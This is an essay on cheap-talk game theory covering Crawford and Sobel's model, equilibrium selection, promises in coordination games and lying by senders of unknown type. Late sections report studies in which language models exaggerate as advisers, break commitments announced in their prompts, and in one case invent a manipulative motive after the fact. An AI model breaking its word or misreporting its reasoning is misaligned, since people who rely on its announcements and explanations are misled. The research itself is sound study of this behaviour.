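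Neighbouring actions must also be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. At the state t where the sender switches from one action to the next, her target t + b lies exactly halfway between them. The lower action is an average of states no higher than t, so it is at least b below her target, and the higher action must be the same distance above it.

The same indifference fixes the lengths of the intervals. Let one interval run from x to y and the next from y to z. The receiver answers with the midpoints, (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. A sender in the boundary state y is indifferent when her target is halfway between these midpoints:

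y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighboring intervals were equally long, the state at their boundary would lie midway between the two actions, and the sender, who wants an action b above the state, would prefer the upper one. To make the sender indifferent, the midpoint between the actions has to rise by b, so the upper action has to rise by 2b and its interval has to grow by 4b.

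With N intervals and a first interval of length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1, so NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, which gives

L = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if L is positive, which means that N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest N that satisfies this is

N* = ⌈ −1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two intervals require 2 < 1/(2b), or b below 1/4. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling remains, even though both players still want higher actions in higher states.

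| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0, 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74, 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0, 0.01, 0.18, 0.51, 1 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0, 0.01, 0.35, 1 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.083 |

A sender who wants higher actions is more believable when she says that the state is low, so her description is always more precise for low states than for high ones.

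### A bias of one tenth

When b is 0.1, N(N − 1) must be less than 5, so at most two intervals are possible. With two intervals, the first has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The sender in effect says "low" for states from 0 to 0.3 and "high" for states from 0.3 to 1, and the receiver responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high".

In the boundary state, 0.3, her ideal action is 0.4. Both available actions, 0.15 and 0.65, are 0.25 away from it, so she is indifferent. In state 0.2 her ideal is 0.3, and she prefers 0.15 to 0.65 because it is closer (a distance of 0.15 rather than 0.35). In state 0.35 her ideal is 0.45, and she prefers 0.65. She never wants to send the wrong message, although in state 0.35 she would much prefer a third message that led to an action closer to 0.45.

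A state that is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length ℓ differs from the midpoint by a mean squared distance of ℓ²/12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also ℓ, gives the receiver's expected loss:

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.37/12 ≈ 0.031

Babbling would cost him about 0.083, so one word from a biased sender removes more than 60% of his expected loss.

The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². Her loss is about 0.041 at this equilibrium and about 0.093 under babbling, but it would be only 0.01 if something forced her to report the state exactly. She would gain more from being believed than she would lose by giving up the chance to exaggerate, whereas in matching pennies a player who could make herself believed would be worse off. The sender can't get the benefit of being believed by promising to be honest, because once she has seen the state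 she would want to break the promise.

### Vague but not misleading

The conflict of interest makes the sender's messages less precise, but it doesn't raise the receiver's average action. After "low" he chooses 0.15 and after "high" he chooses 0.65, each the average of the states in which he hears that word. He is often wrong. If the state is 0.31, he overshoots by 0.34, and if it is 0.95, he falls short by 0.3. But these errors cancel out over many rounds, so his average action is 0.5, the same as the average state, even though the sender wanted it to be 0.1 higher.

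Her messages are not deceptive by Sobel's test either. In state 0.5, for example, her only alternative to "high" is "low", which would make him rule out the true state.

Whether the sender lies depends on her wording. The equilibrium determines what the receiver learns, but she can use any words that distinguish the two intervals. When the state is above 0.3, she could truthfully say "It is above 0.3." She could also say "0.95" every time, which would nearly always be false, and he would still choose 0.65. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect inflated wording. They assume that messages have a shared order from low to high and that both players respect it. In the equilibrium their method selects, a sender with an upward bias uses only the highest messages. The inflation misleads nobody because the receiver expects it,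 as readers do when recommendation letters call every candidate outstanding.

The receiver could be better off if he were more gullible. If he took every number literally and the sender added 0.1 to the state, his action would be 0.1 too high nearly every time, but his expected loss would be at most 0.01, compared with 0.031 at equilibrium. The sender would get almost exactly what she wanted. Both gain because the exact state gets through. This isn't an equilibrium, because he would do better still by subtracting 0.1, and that correction sets off the spiral of exaggeration. A rational receiver avoids being systematically misled, but gets only vague advice as a result.

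### How general the result is

Quadratic losses and equally likely states only simplify the arithmetic. The same pattern of intervals appears whenever each player has a single best action in each state, both want higher actions in higher states, and the sender's best action is always above the receiver's by at least some fixed amount. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further conditions, the receiver does better as the players' preferences become more similar, provided they play the equilibrium with the most intervals.

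Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to the faulty step and a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds. The error doesn't affect the case above, where the formula for L shows directly which equilibria exist.

A more serious limit is that the state is a single number. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and wants only to make a sale. She can't credibly praise either good on its own, for the same reason that Sally could not credibly claim high ability. But she can credibly say which is better, because she gains nothing by misreporting it. If the two values and the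 value of not buying are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. So advice about several things at once can be informative even when the sender's wishes don't depend on the state. Such equilibria may not be sturdy, though, because the seller is indifferent between her messages. Wolitzky points out that small private preferences, such as a slightly better margin on one good, might decide what she says.

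### Which equilibrium will the players reach?

The formula for N* gives only the largest possible number of intervals. Every smaller number also gives an equilibrium, down to a single interval, which is babbling. With a bias of 0.01, the theory allows seven different outcomes, from almost precise advice to none, so one could object that it predicts very little.

Both players do better on average with more intervals, which is the usual reason for expecting the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, moving from babbling to two intervals reduces each player's expected loss by about 0.05. But these averages are taken before the sender sees the state, and she speaks after seeing it. In state 0.4 she wants an action of 0.5, which babbling gives her, while the two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.65. She prefers babbling in every state between about 0.23 and 0.47, a quarter of the range.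 *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) therefore argues that average payoffs are not a compelling reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

Game theorists often narrow down equilibria by asking what a receiver should believe after an unexpected message. That doesn't work for cheap talk, because the sender in a babbling equilibrium can use every available message at random, so no message is unexpected. Joseph Farrell suggested that some messages always go unused, and that the receiver should believe a new claim if exactly the senders it describes would gain from his believing it. This test is too strong. In the two-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.1, a sender could announce "the state is above 0.63". A receiver who believed her would choose about 0.82, and all senders in states above 0.63, and no others, would prefer this to 0.65. The claim passes,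 so the test rejects the equilibrium. It also rejects babbling, and in the quadratic case with equally likely states it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium satisfies it if a sender who has seen the lowest possible state, 0, does at least as well as she would if she could prove the state to the receiver.

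With a bias of 0.1, she wants an action of 0.1 when the state is 0. If he knew the state, he would choose 0, which is 0.1 too low for her. Under babbling he chooses 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, so she would rather reveal the state, and babbling fails the test. With two intervals he chooses 0.15, which is only 0.05 too high, so she would rather not reveal it, and the equilibrium passes.

In general, with quadratic losses and equally likely states, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. The sender in state 0 gets the action L/2 and wants b. She is content if L/2 is no more than 2b, because then it is at least as close to b as 0 is. So an equilibrium with N intervals passes when L ≤ 4b. Substituting the formula for L gives 1 ≤ 2bN(N + 1), which is exactly the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals not to exist.

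The condition is plausible because a sender who wants a higher action has no obvious reason to claim falsely that the state is as low as possible. Chen and colleagues support the condition by adding evidence to the game. Letting the sender prove that the state is no higher than it really is creates no new equilibrium outcomes. It also removes every equilibrium that fails the condition, because a sender in state 0 would do better by proving that the state is 0. If the sender could instead prove that the state is no lower than it really is, she would end up revealing every state. A sender in the highest state would prove it, a sender in the next highest would do the same to avoid being taken for something lower, and so on down.

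In their other argument, there is a small chance that the sender always states the exact truth and, independently, a small chance that the receiver takes every number literally. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and all strategic senders babble. In the highest states, they want an action at least as high as any the receiver would take, so they say "1" in case he takes it literally. Babbling requires all strategic senders to sound the same, so the rest must say "1" too. Any lower number can then come only from an honest sender, and even a strategic receiver believes it. A strategic sender in state 0 can therefore say "0.1" and get exactly the action she wants, so babbling is not an equilibrium. As the chances of honesty and gullibility shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition. Slightly reducing the sender's utility when she lies has the same effect.

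This argument depends on the assumption that higher states lead to higher messages. Chen and colleagues report that, without this assumption, every original equilibrium can survive a little honesty and gullibility in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

Gordon and colleagues rely more heavily on that assumption. Their simplest example is a game of pure common interest with two states, essentially the guessing game with an aligned sender. In one of its equilibria, the sender randomises between the normal code and the reversed one, and the receiver randomises between reading her normally and in reverse. Standard tests don't exclude this equilibrium. But if neither player may use the reversed code, the normal code is never worse for the sender than saying the same word in both states, and is sometimes better. Reading the message normally is likewise never worse for the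 receiver than ignoring it, and is sometimes better. Once both players discard the worse strategies, only the informative equilibrium is left. In the model with a biased sender, repeating this step many times leaves the equilibrium with the most intervals. Players who repeatedly adjust to each other's last strategy also reach this equilibrium, again provided that they keep to the order of the messages.

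These arguments make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable prediction for people who share a language. Blume (1996), in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, tried to do without a shared language. A population that has settled on one equilibrium can move to another if the new strategies are already best replies to the old ones, so that nobody loses by switching early. Unused messages make this possible because the sender can give them new meanings without changing what the other messages mean. When interests are close enough, a weaker version of his condition rules out babbling. But Blume assumes that players can recognise an equilibrium and doesn't derive this from simple learning rules, so his argument doesn't guarantee the same result for reinforcement learners, which start with neither a language nor any idea of what an equilibrium is.

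### Language models as biased advisers

Language models already share a language with their users, and many were trained on text about this game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the sender's position. Each prompt gave the state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's own goal, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers tested the same 200 states at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and some included a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. The study made 39,569 calls to the models. The first 12,000, to four models, followed a plan the researchers had registered in advance. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

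A statistical program, the decoder, played the receiver. It estimated the average state behind each message from other messages that the same model had sent under the same conditions, and used this average as its action. The researchers then sorted the states and actions into 20 equal ranges each, calculated the mutual information between them, and scaled it so that 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

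| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages for the models leave out Llama-3.3-70B, because 16.4% of its messages broke the format rules. The models' messages carried less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but still far more than the equilibrium level, about 4.5 times as much at the largest bias. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than equilibrium allows. Asking the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made a negligible difference.

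Most messages were bare numbers, typically the state plus the bias. For example, when the state was 0.4 and the bias was 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. With no bias, the reports matched the state exactly.

It is hard to say whether this is lying, because "0.52" is false as a report of the state but accurate as a recommendation of the number the sender wants the receiver to choose. A receiver who took it literally would choose 0.52 and give the sender her ideal outcome. But the decoder had learned from many such messages that the state was always 0.12 lower, so it chose 0.40. The sender's loss was therefore about b², the same as if she had reported the state honestly. At a bias of 0.04, for example, b² is 0.0016, and the median loss was 0.00164.

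The models' strategy is not an equilibrium, since a sender who knew that the receiver subtracts 0.12 would add 0.24, but switching to the equilibrium strategy would not have helped them. In the equilibrium with a bias of 0.12, the receiver has two fixed responses, and the sender can only choose between them. Here the decoder adjusted to whatever policy the model followed and recovered as much as the messages contained, so vaguer messages only increased the error, which counts against both sides. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate that at that bias the sender would have lost about 0.050 with the equilibrium strategy, against 0.014 with full revelation. Unlike the receiver in the 1982 model, the decoder in effect responded to the sender's policy as a whole, and a sender facing such a receiver should reveal everything. The high information scores are therefore weak evidence that the models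 are honest or that they can't play strategically.

### What the models did with a hint

To test whether the models could produce the equilibrium at all, the researchers told them that it divides the range into ordered intervals and how many there are. They then measured how often a message named the equilibrium interval containing the true state.

| Model | Messages naming a correct interval |
|---|---|
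| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% |
| The four non-reasoning models | At most 0.5% |

The ranges cover the four positive biases. With a bias of 0.01, the hint reduced the information in the reasoning models' messages to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. Without the hint, none of them used the equilibrium under any condition. They generally understood the payoffs, since they gave both players' ideal actions correctly in 41 of 45 test questions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but do not tend to. The hint also raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, so a model that had worked out the equilibrium would have had good reason not to use it here.

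The researchers nearly reported the opposite about capability because the decoder they had registered in advance misread some messages. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from that number to the state. This worked for bare numbers, but with the hint, the same model might send "Interval 7" in one round and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as using two intervals, with an information value of 0.17.

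The corrected decoder reads a stated interval as its midpoint, fits a line only to single numbers, and uses the average state for each bare label. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, with six detectable intervals. The researchers also fixed a fault in the program that counted intervals, which could never have found more than two. Nothing in the original analysis had indicated a problem, and they found it by reading the messages directly. The percentages in the table also come from checking the text directly, so they don't depend on any decoder.

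A model could name the right interval without working it out, because the formula for the intervals is standard and was very likely in the models' training data. As a control, the researchers told the models a number of intervals that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash disregarded the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number and send labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have succeeded with the correct hint by applying a remembered formula to whatever number it was given.

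The study doesn't test what these models would do if vagueness benefited them. The researchers name that as their next experiment. The receiver would have to respond to messages in fixed ways, as he does at equilibrium, instead of being a decoder that learns each sender's habits.

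## Promises and announced plans

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver wants to know a fact that the sender can't change. People also announce what they will do next, which they can control. Such an announcement is a lie if the sender makes it without intending to carry it out. If she means it and later changes her mind, she breaks her word but hasn't lied.

In matching pennies, the opponent learns nothing from an announced move. When the players' interests partly coincide, the listener has to ask whether the speaker will want to do what she said if he believes her, and whether she would have said it even if she planned to do something else.

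### Two tests

Farrell and Rabin turn these questions into two tests. An announcement is self-committing if the sender wants to carry it out once the receiver believes it, and self-signalling if she wants him to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Sally's claim to high ability failed the second test because she wanted the employer to believe it whether or not it was true.

The friendliest case is the game known as battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers the football. (In these tables the rows are the sender's choices, and each cell gives her payoff first.)

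| | He goes to the ballet | He goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the ballet | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She goes to the football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If she says "I'm going to the ballet" and he believes her, he will go there, and so will she. If she were secretly planning to go to the football, she would want him there too, so she would have no reason to say "ballet". The announcement therefore passes both tests. It also gets her the evening she prefers, so she benefits from being the one who speaks, even though she never lies. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) points out that coordination is much harder if both announce at once, since they may name different places.

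The prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 9, 9 | 1, 12 |
| She defects | 12, 1 | 7, 7 |

Suppose she says, "I will cooperate." Even if he believes her and cooperates, she earns 12 by defecting and 9 by keeping her word, so the announcement is not self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because she wants him to cooperate whatever she plans to do. A rational receiver ignores her and would defect in any case.

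In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve:

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| She goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The threat "I'm going straight" is self-committing. If he believes it, he swerves, and going straight then earns her 5 rather than 3. But if she had secretly decided to swerve, she would still want him to believe it, because she would then get 3 instead of 1. The threat therefore fails the second test, and he can't tell whether she means it. "I'm going to swerve" is also self-committing, but she never wants him to believe it, because he would then go straight.

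### Aumann's objection

The two tests also disagree in a game where the players have far more in common. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, while either can catch a hare alone. Robert Aumann used these payoffs in 1990:

| | He hunts stag | He hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| She hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| She hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is better for both players, but hunting hare is safer, because a hare hunter earns at least 7 and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. A player should hunt stag only if the chance that the other will do so is at least 7/8.

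Aumann argued that the message "I will hunt stag" conveys nothing about what the sender will do, because she wants the receiver to hunt stag whatever she plans. If she plans to hunt hare, she earns 8 when he hunts stag and 7 when he hunts hare, so she will send the message either way. The message is still self-committing, meaning that she does best to keep her word if he believes her, since she then earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare.

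The sender gains from this lie only when she doubts that the receiver will believe her. If she were sure he would, she would do better by telling the truth. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will hunt stag. She then earns 7.2 on average by hunting stag and 7.8 by hunting hare. So she hunts hare to be safe, and says "stag" because the message can't lower her payoff and might raise it.

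*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) describes the dispute as one about which tests an announcement has to pass. Joseph Farrell held that a self-committing announcement deserves belief, while Aumann also required it to be self-signalling. Equilibrium analysis doesn't settle the dispute, because neither player gains by deviating when the receiver trusts the word "stag" and both hunt stag, or when he ignores it and both hunt hare.

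Farrell replied in 1988, before Aumann's article appeared in print, that whether Aumann is right depends on when the sender chooses her move. If she chooses before she speaks, Aumann is right, because she wants the receiver to hunt stag whatever she has chosen. If she speaks first, she can still choose the move that suits the belief she has created, and Farrell thought this case was "rather unclear". He and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would lead the players to hunt stag anyway. John Harsanyi, who had helped to build the standard theory of how players choose among equilibria, wrote in 1995 that Aumann had convinced him to select equilibria by their safety alone and to disregard how high their payoffs are.

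### What people did

Charness tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. One member of each pair completed a form that read "I intend to play", the other read it, and then both chose. He used three sets of payoffs, the riskiest being Aumann's multiplied by ten.

In 95% of cases, senders announced that they would hunt stag. After that announcement, both players hunted stag in 282 of 315 cases. In sessions without messages, both did so in only 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the payoffs, and players shifted towards hare in later rounds.

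With Aumann's own payoffs, senders announced the stag on 89 of 90 forms and then hunted it 79 times. They therefore kept their word in 88.8% of cases, just above the 87.5% at which trusting them becomes worthwhile. In eight of the other ten cases, the receiver trusted the sender and earned nothing, while the sender earned 80 pesetas instead of the 90 she would have earned by keeping her word.

A control session ruled out the idea that people simply felt bound by what they had written. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, again multiplied by ten, senders announced cooperation 79% of the time and then kept their word about one time in ten. Receivers cooperated about as rarely. Some people do keep promises they would gain by breaking, but few did here.

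Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders record their move before they wrote the message. Behaviour became erratic and moved towards Aumann's prediction. The results were not dramatically different from those without messages, and the remaining difference is statistically significant only under a less strict test.

Other experiments that Charness reviews support Farrell less. Clark and colleagues (1997) had both players send messages in a game where, as in Aumann's, hare hunters gain from being believed. Players announced stag 81% of the time but hunted it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they couldn't talk. Even after both had announced stag, they hunted it only half the time. The same researchers also ran a game in which hunting hare earns the same whatever the other player does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. In that game, players hunted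 stag 96% of the time after both had announced it. The comparison isn't exact, since hunting stag in the second game also requires slightly less confidence that the other player will do the same (80% instead of 87.5%), but it suggests that people notice when a speaker would say the same thing whatever they planned to do.

Risk cannot explain why Charness found so much more trust than Clark did, because Charness's riskiest game also required 87.5% confidence. Only one player spoke in Charness's experiment, and deceiving the other player was worth less relative to the prize (10 pesetas against 90, compared with 200 points against 1,000 in Clark's game). Either difference might explain the gap in trust.

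Players can learn what a partner will do from past actions as well as from talk. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares cheap talk with letting players see what their opponent did in the previous round, across three simple games. Both produced more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information, and how well each worked varied systematically with the game.

Aumann's argument is therefore a real reason for distrust, but people won't necessarily ignore the message. Charness mentions a model by Hurkens that would explain why. The model predicts that the players will reach the better equilibrium if lying causes the sender even a little discomfort.

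### Promises that language models did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models act as they have announced. They used six games with three to five players:

| Game | Each player's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
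| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 if half or more go; 0 for staying |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The player's own catch, or 0 for all if the total exceeds three per player |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
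| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the player's own |

The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which now have successors. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the rules, told it to maximise its payout, and stated what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced. The model then chose its action. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

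On average the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases. Shi and colleagues count every such departure as a lie, and sort the lies by what would happen if everybody else did as they had announced:

| Kind of departure | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
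| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

The headline rate needs to be compared with that of a player who ignores her own announcement. She would contradict it half the time in games with two options and five times in six in games with six. There are three games of each kind, so her overall rate would be 66.7%. GPT-5-mini had exactly this rate at every group size. The other models ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and all but Gemini were below 66.7%. The average model therefore contradicted its announcement less often than it would have if it had ignored it.

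The public goods game is more revealing because keeping a promise to contribute there lowers the model's own payoff and benefits the other players. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B departed from the announcement in 83% of cases, as a player who always contributes nothing would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42% to 49% of cases, and Qwen3-30B never did. Qwen3-30B's consistency looks more like copying a number from the prompt than honesty toward the other players, because it also stuck to the announced number nearly every time in the weakest-link game, where it usually could have raised its own payoff without hurting anyone.

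### Is this deception?

The experiment doesn't test deception in the sense of causing a false belief for gain. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, so no model chose what to say or misreported a plan of its own. There was also no one to deceive, because each trial involved a single model and the other players existed only as lines in its prompt. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. They may be right, but a model could also respond differently to a promise it had thought about than to one that a prompt attributes to it.

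Some of the departures are also good for everyone. In the paper's worked example, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two and the others four each, for a total of ten. If the model catches two as announced, everyone gets nothing. If it catches one instead, it gets one fish, the others get four each and the lake survives, but the researchers record a win-win lie. An honest person in that position would change her plan and tell the others if she could, but the experiment gave the models no way to do so.

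The researchers had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 departures and score each from 1 to 5 on whether the model recognised what it was doing. In 49.6% of them the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change. At the other end of the scale, 16% used words such as "lie" or "break promise", or reasoned strategically about the announcements. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without verbalised awareness, and that the main failure is unreflective pursuit of payoff. Their detailed counts support this less clearly, since the two lowest scores cover more than half the departures for only four of the nine models. The share that never mentioned the announcement was 83% for GPT-5-mini but 19% for Qwen3-235B.

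When a model's short explanation omits something, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't consider it. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some developers filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. A high score can also mislead. In one case that the judge scored 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", but the researchers had supplied the zero, and the model made up a manipulative motive for it afterwards. In a low-scoring example, Qwen3-30B reasoned that catching more fish would violate its promise and that zero was optimal, yet its recorded choice was five, which looks like a mistake rather than a betrayal.

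The study measures how far a statement in the prompt about an earlier commitment restrains a model instructed to maximise its payout. The statement restrained most of the models somewhat and a few hardly at all. This behaviour matters to anyone who plans to rely on agents' announcements, whether or not it is called deception. Testing whether models deceive requires a setting in which they write their own promises and someone acts on them, as in the board game Diplomacy.

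### Messages that steady repeated play

In two other studies from 2026, models wrote their own messages to a real partner, though the research question was different. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In half the conditions, each model sent its partner one sentence before every move. The researchers averaged the cooperation rate across all pairs in each round and measured how far the average strayed from a smooth curve. Messages made the rate significantly steadier in 17 of 24 combinations of model and story (rival firms, friends, nations and so on).

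In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) extended the design to four games and 19,200 pairs, and counted how often each model switched its action from one round to the next. One game was chicken, which they call Snowdrift. Another was a stag hunt in which, as in Aumann's, a player who hunts hare still wants the other to hunt stag. The models switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

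Much of that drop comes from an odd baseline. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 mostly switched between the two actions every round, even in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that this may be just a tendency not to repeat the last answer. The messages therefore worked partly by breaking a mechanical habit.

The content of the messages mattered less than one might expect. The researchers replayed recorded games with the latest message removed or replaced, and calculated how likely the model would be to switch. Four sentences of filler, beginning "The sky is blue", made three of the four models less likely to switch when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text. In Falcon 3 and Granite, the filler reduced switching at least as much as the partner's real message did. The real message clearly had a stronger effect only in Qwen.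 When the prompt presented the same filler as the partner's message, all four models became more likely to switch.

Neither measure shows whether anyone told the truth. A model that promised to cooperate in every round and defected in every round would count as perfectly steady. The second study also reports that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42% of rounds to 72%, and that the better outcome in the stag hunt rose from 56% to 83%. If most messages promised cooperation, the models can't have broken most of their promises, but Lorè and colleagues don't compare what each model said with what it then did.

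Repetition also changes the incentives. In a single prisoner's dilemma a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, but a player who expects more rounds may keep it to avoid retaliation, and these models did not know when the game would end. Even if they kept their promises here, that would not show that they would do so when nobody could punish them. Lore and Heydari leave open whether larger models would use the same channel to deceive. The transcripts already contain both the promises and the moves, so checking whether they match would be an easy first step.

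## Hidden friends and enemies: how trust makes lying pay

In the games so far, the receiver has always known what the sender wants, and this protects him. But people often have to decide whether to believe someone before they know whose side she is on. A rational receiver may then believe a lie, and the liar gains by it.

### The guessing game with an unknown sender

In this version of the guessing game, the sender is a random member of a large population. A share A of the population is aligned with the receiver, and the rest are opposed. The receiver knows A but not which kind of sender he has met.

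Suppose the receiver is more likely to guess heads after hearing "heads" than after hearing "tails". Then an aligned sender does best to tell the truth and an opposed sender does best to lie, so each message is true with probability A, the probability that the sender is aligned.

If A is above one half, he wins a share A of the rounds by following every message, which beats the half he would win by ignoring them. Nobody gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. If A is below one half, the messages are false more often than true, and he would do better to guess the opposite of what he hears. But then the opposed senders would switch to the truth and the aligned ones to lies, and the opposite guess would usually be wrong too. Only babbling is left. (Babbling is also an equilibrium above one half, as in every cheap-talk game.)

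| Aligned senders | Rounds the receiver wins | Successful lies, as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 51% | 49% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Successful lies jump from zero to nearly half of all messages as A passes one half, then become steadily rarer as A rises further. When A is just above one half, the receiver gains little by listening and is wrong almost as often as if he guessed.

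An opposed sender wins every round in which the receiver listens, whether 51% or 99% of senders are aligned. Under babbling, she wins half the rounds. A larger share of aligned senders therefore makes lies rarer but doesn't reduce what each liar gains by lying.

A receiver who could recognise and ignore the opposed senders would do better. If A is 75%, he would win 87.5% of the rounds instead of 75%.

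Aligned senders might also tell the truth out of habit, whatever the receiver does. Opposed senders then have a reason to lie even when A is small. If 20% of senders are always truthful, the others lie five times in eight, so half of all messages are true. The receiver learns nothing from them, and the liars gain no more than they would by babbling.

### What carries over to other games

In any such game, the liars depend on the truthful senders to keep a rational receiver listening.

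The threshold of one half is specific to the fair coin. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the receiver would guess heads anyway, and "tails" changes his mind only if more than 80% of senders are aligned. With a six-sided die, a blind guess is right only one time in six. If the opposed senders pick a wrong number at random, he does better to follow the messages once A exceeds one sixth, so up to five messages in six could be successful lies. The threshold also depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. If he gains 1 from a right guess, loses 9 from a wrong one and can pass for 0, he listens only when A is above 90%, and successful lies never exceed 10%.

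There may be no threshold if the other senders have a fixed agenda. Suppose they want the receiver to guess heads whatever the coin shows, so they always say "heads". Then "tails" can come only from an aligned sender, and the receiver can believe it. After "heads", his probability for heads is 1/(2 − A), which is above one half. He therefore follows both messages however few senders are aligned, and successful lies make up (1 − A)/2 of all messages.

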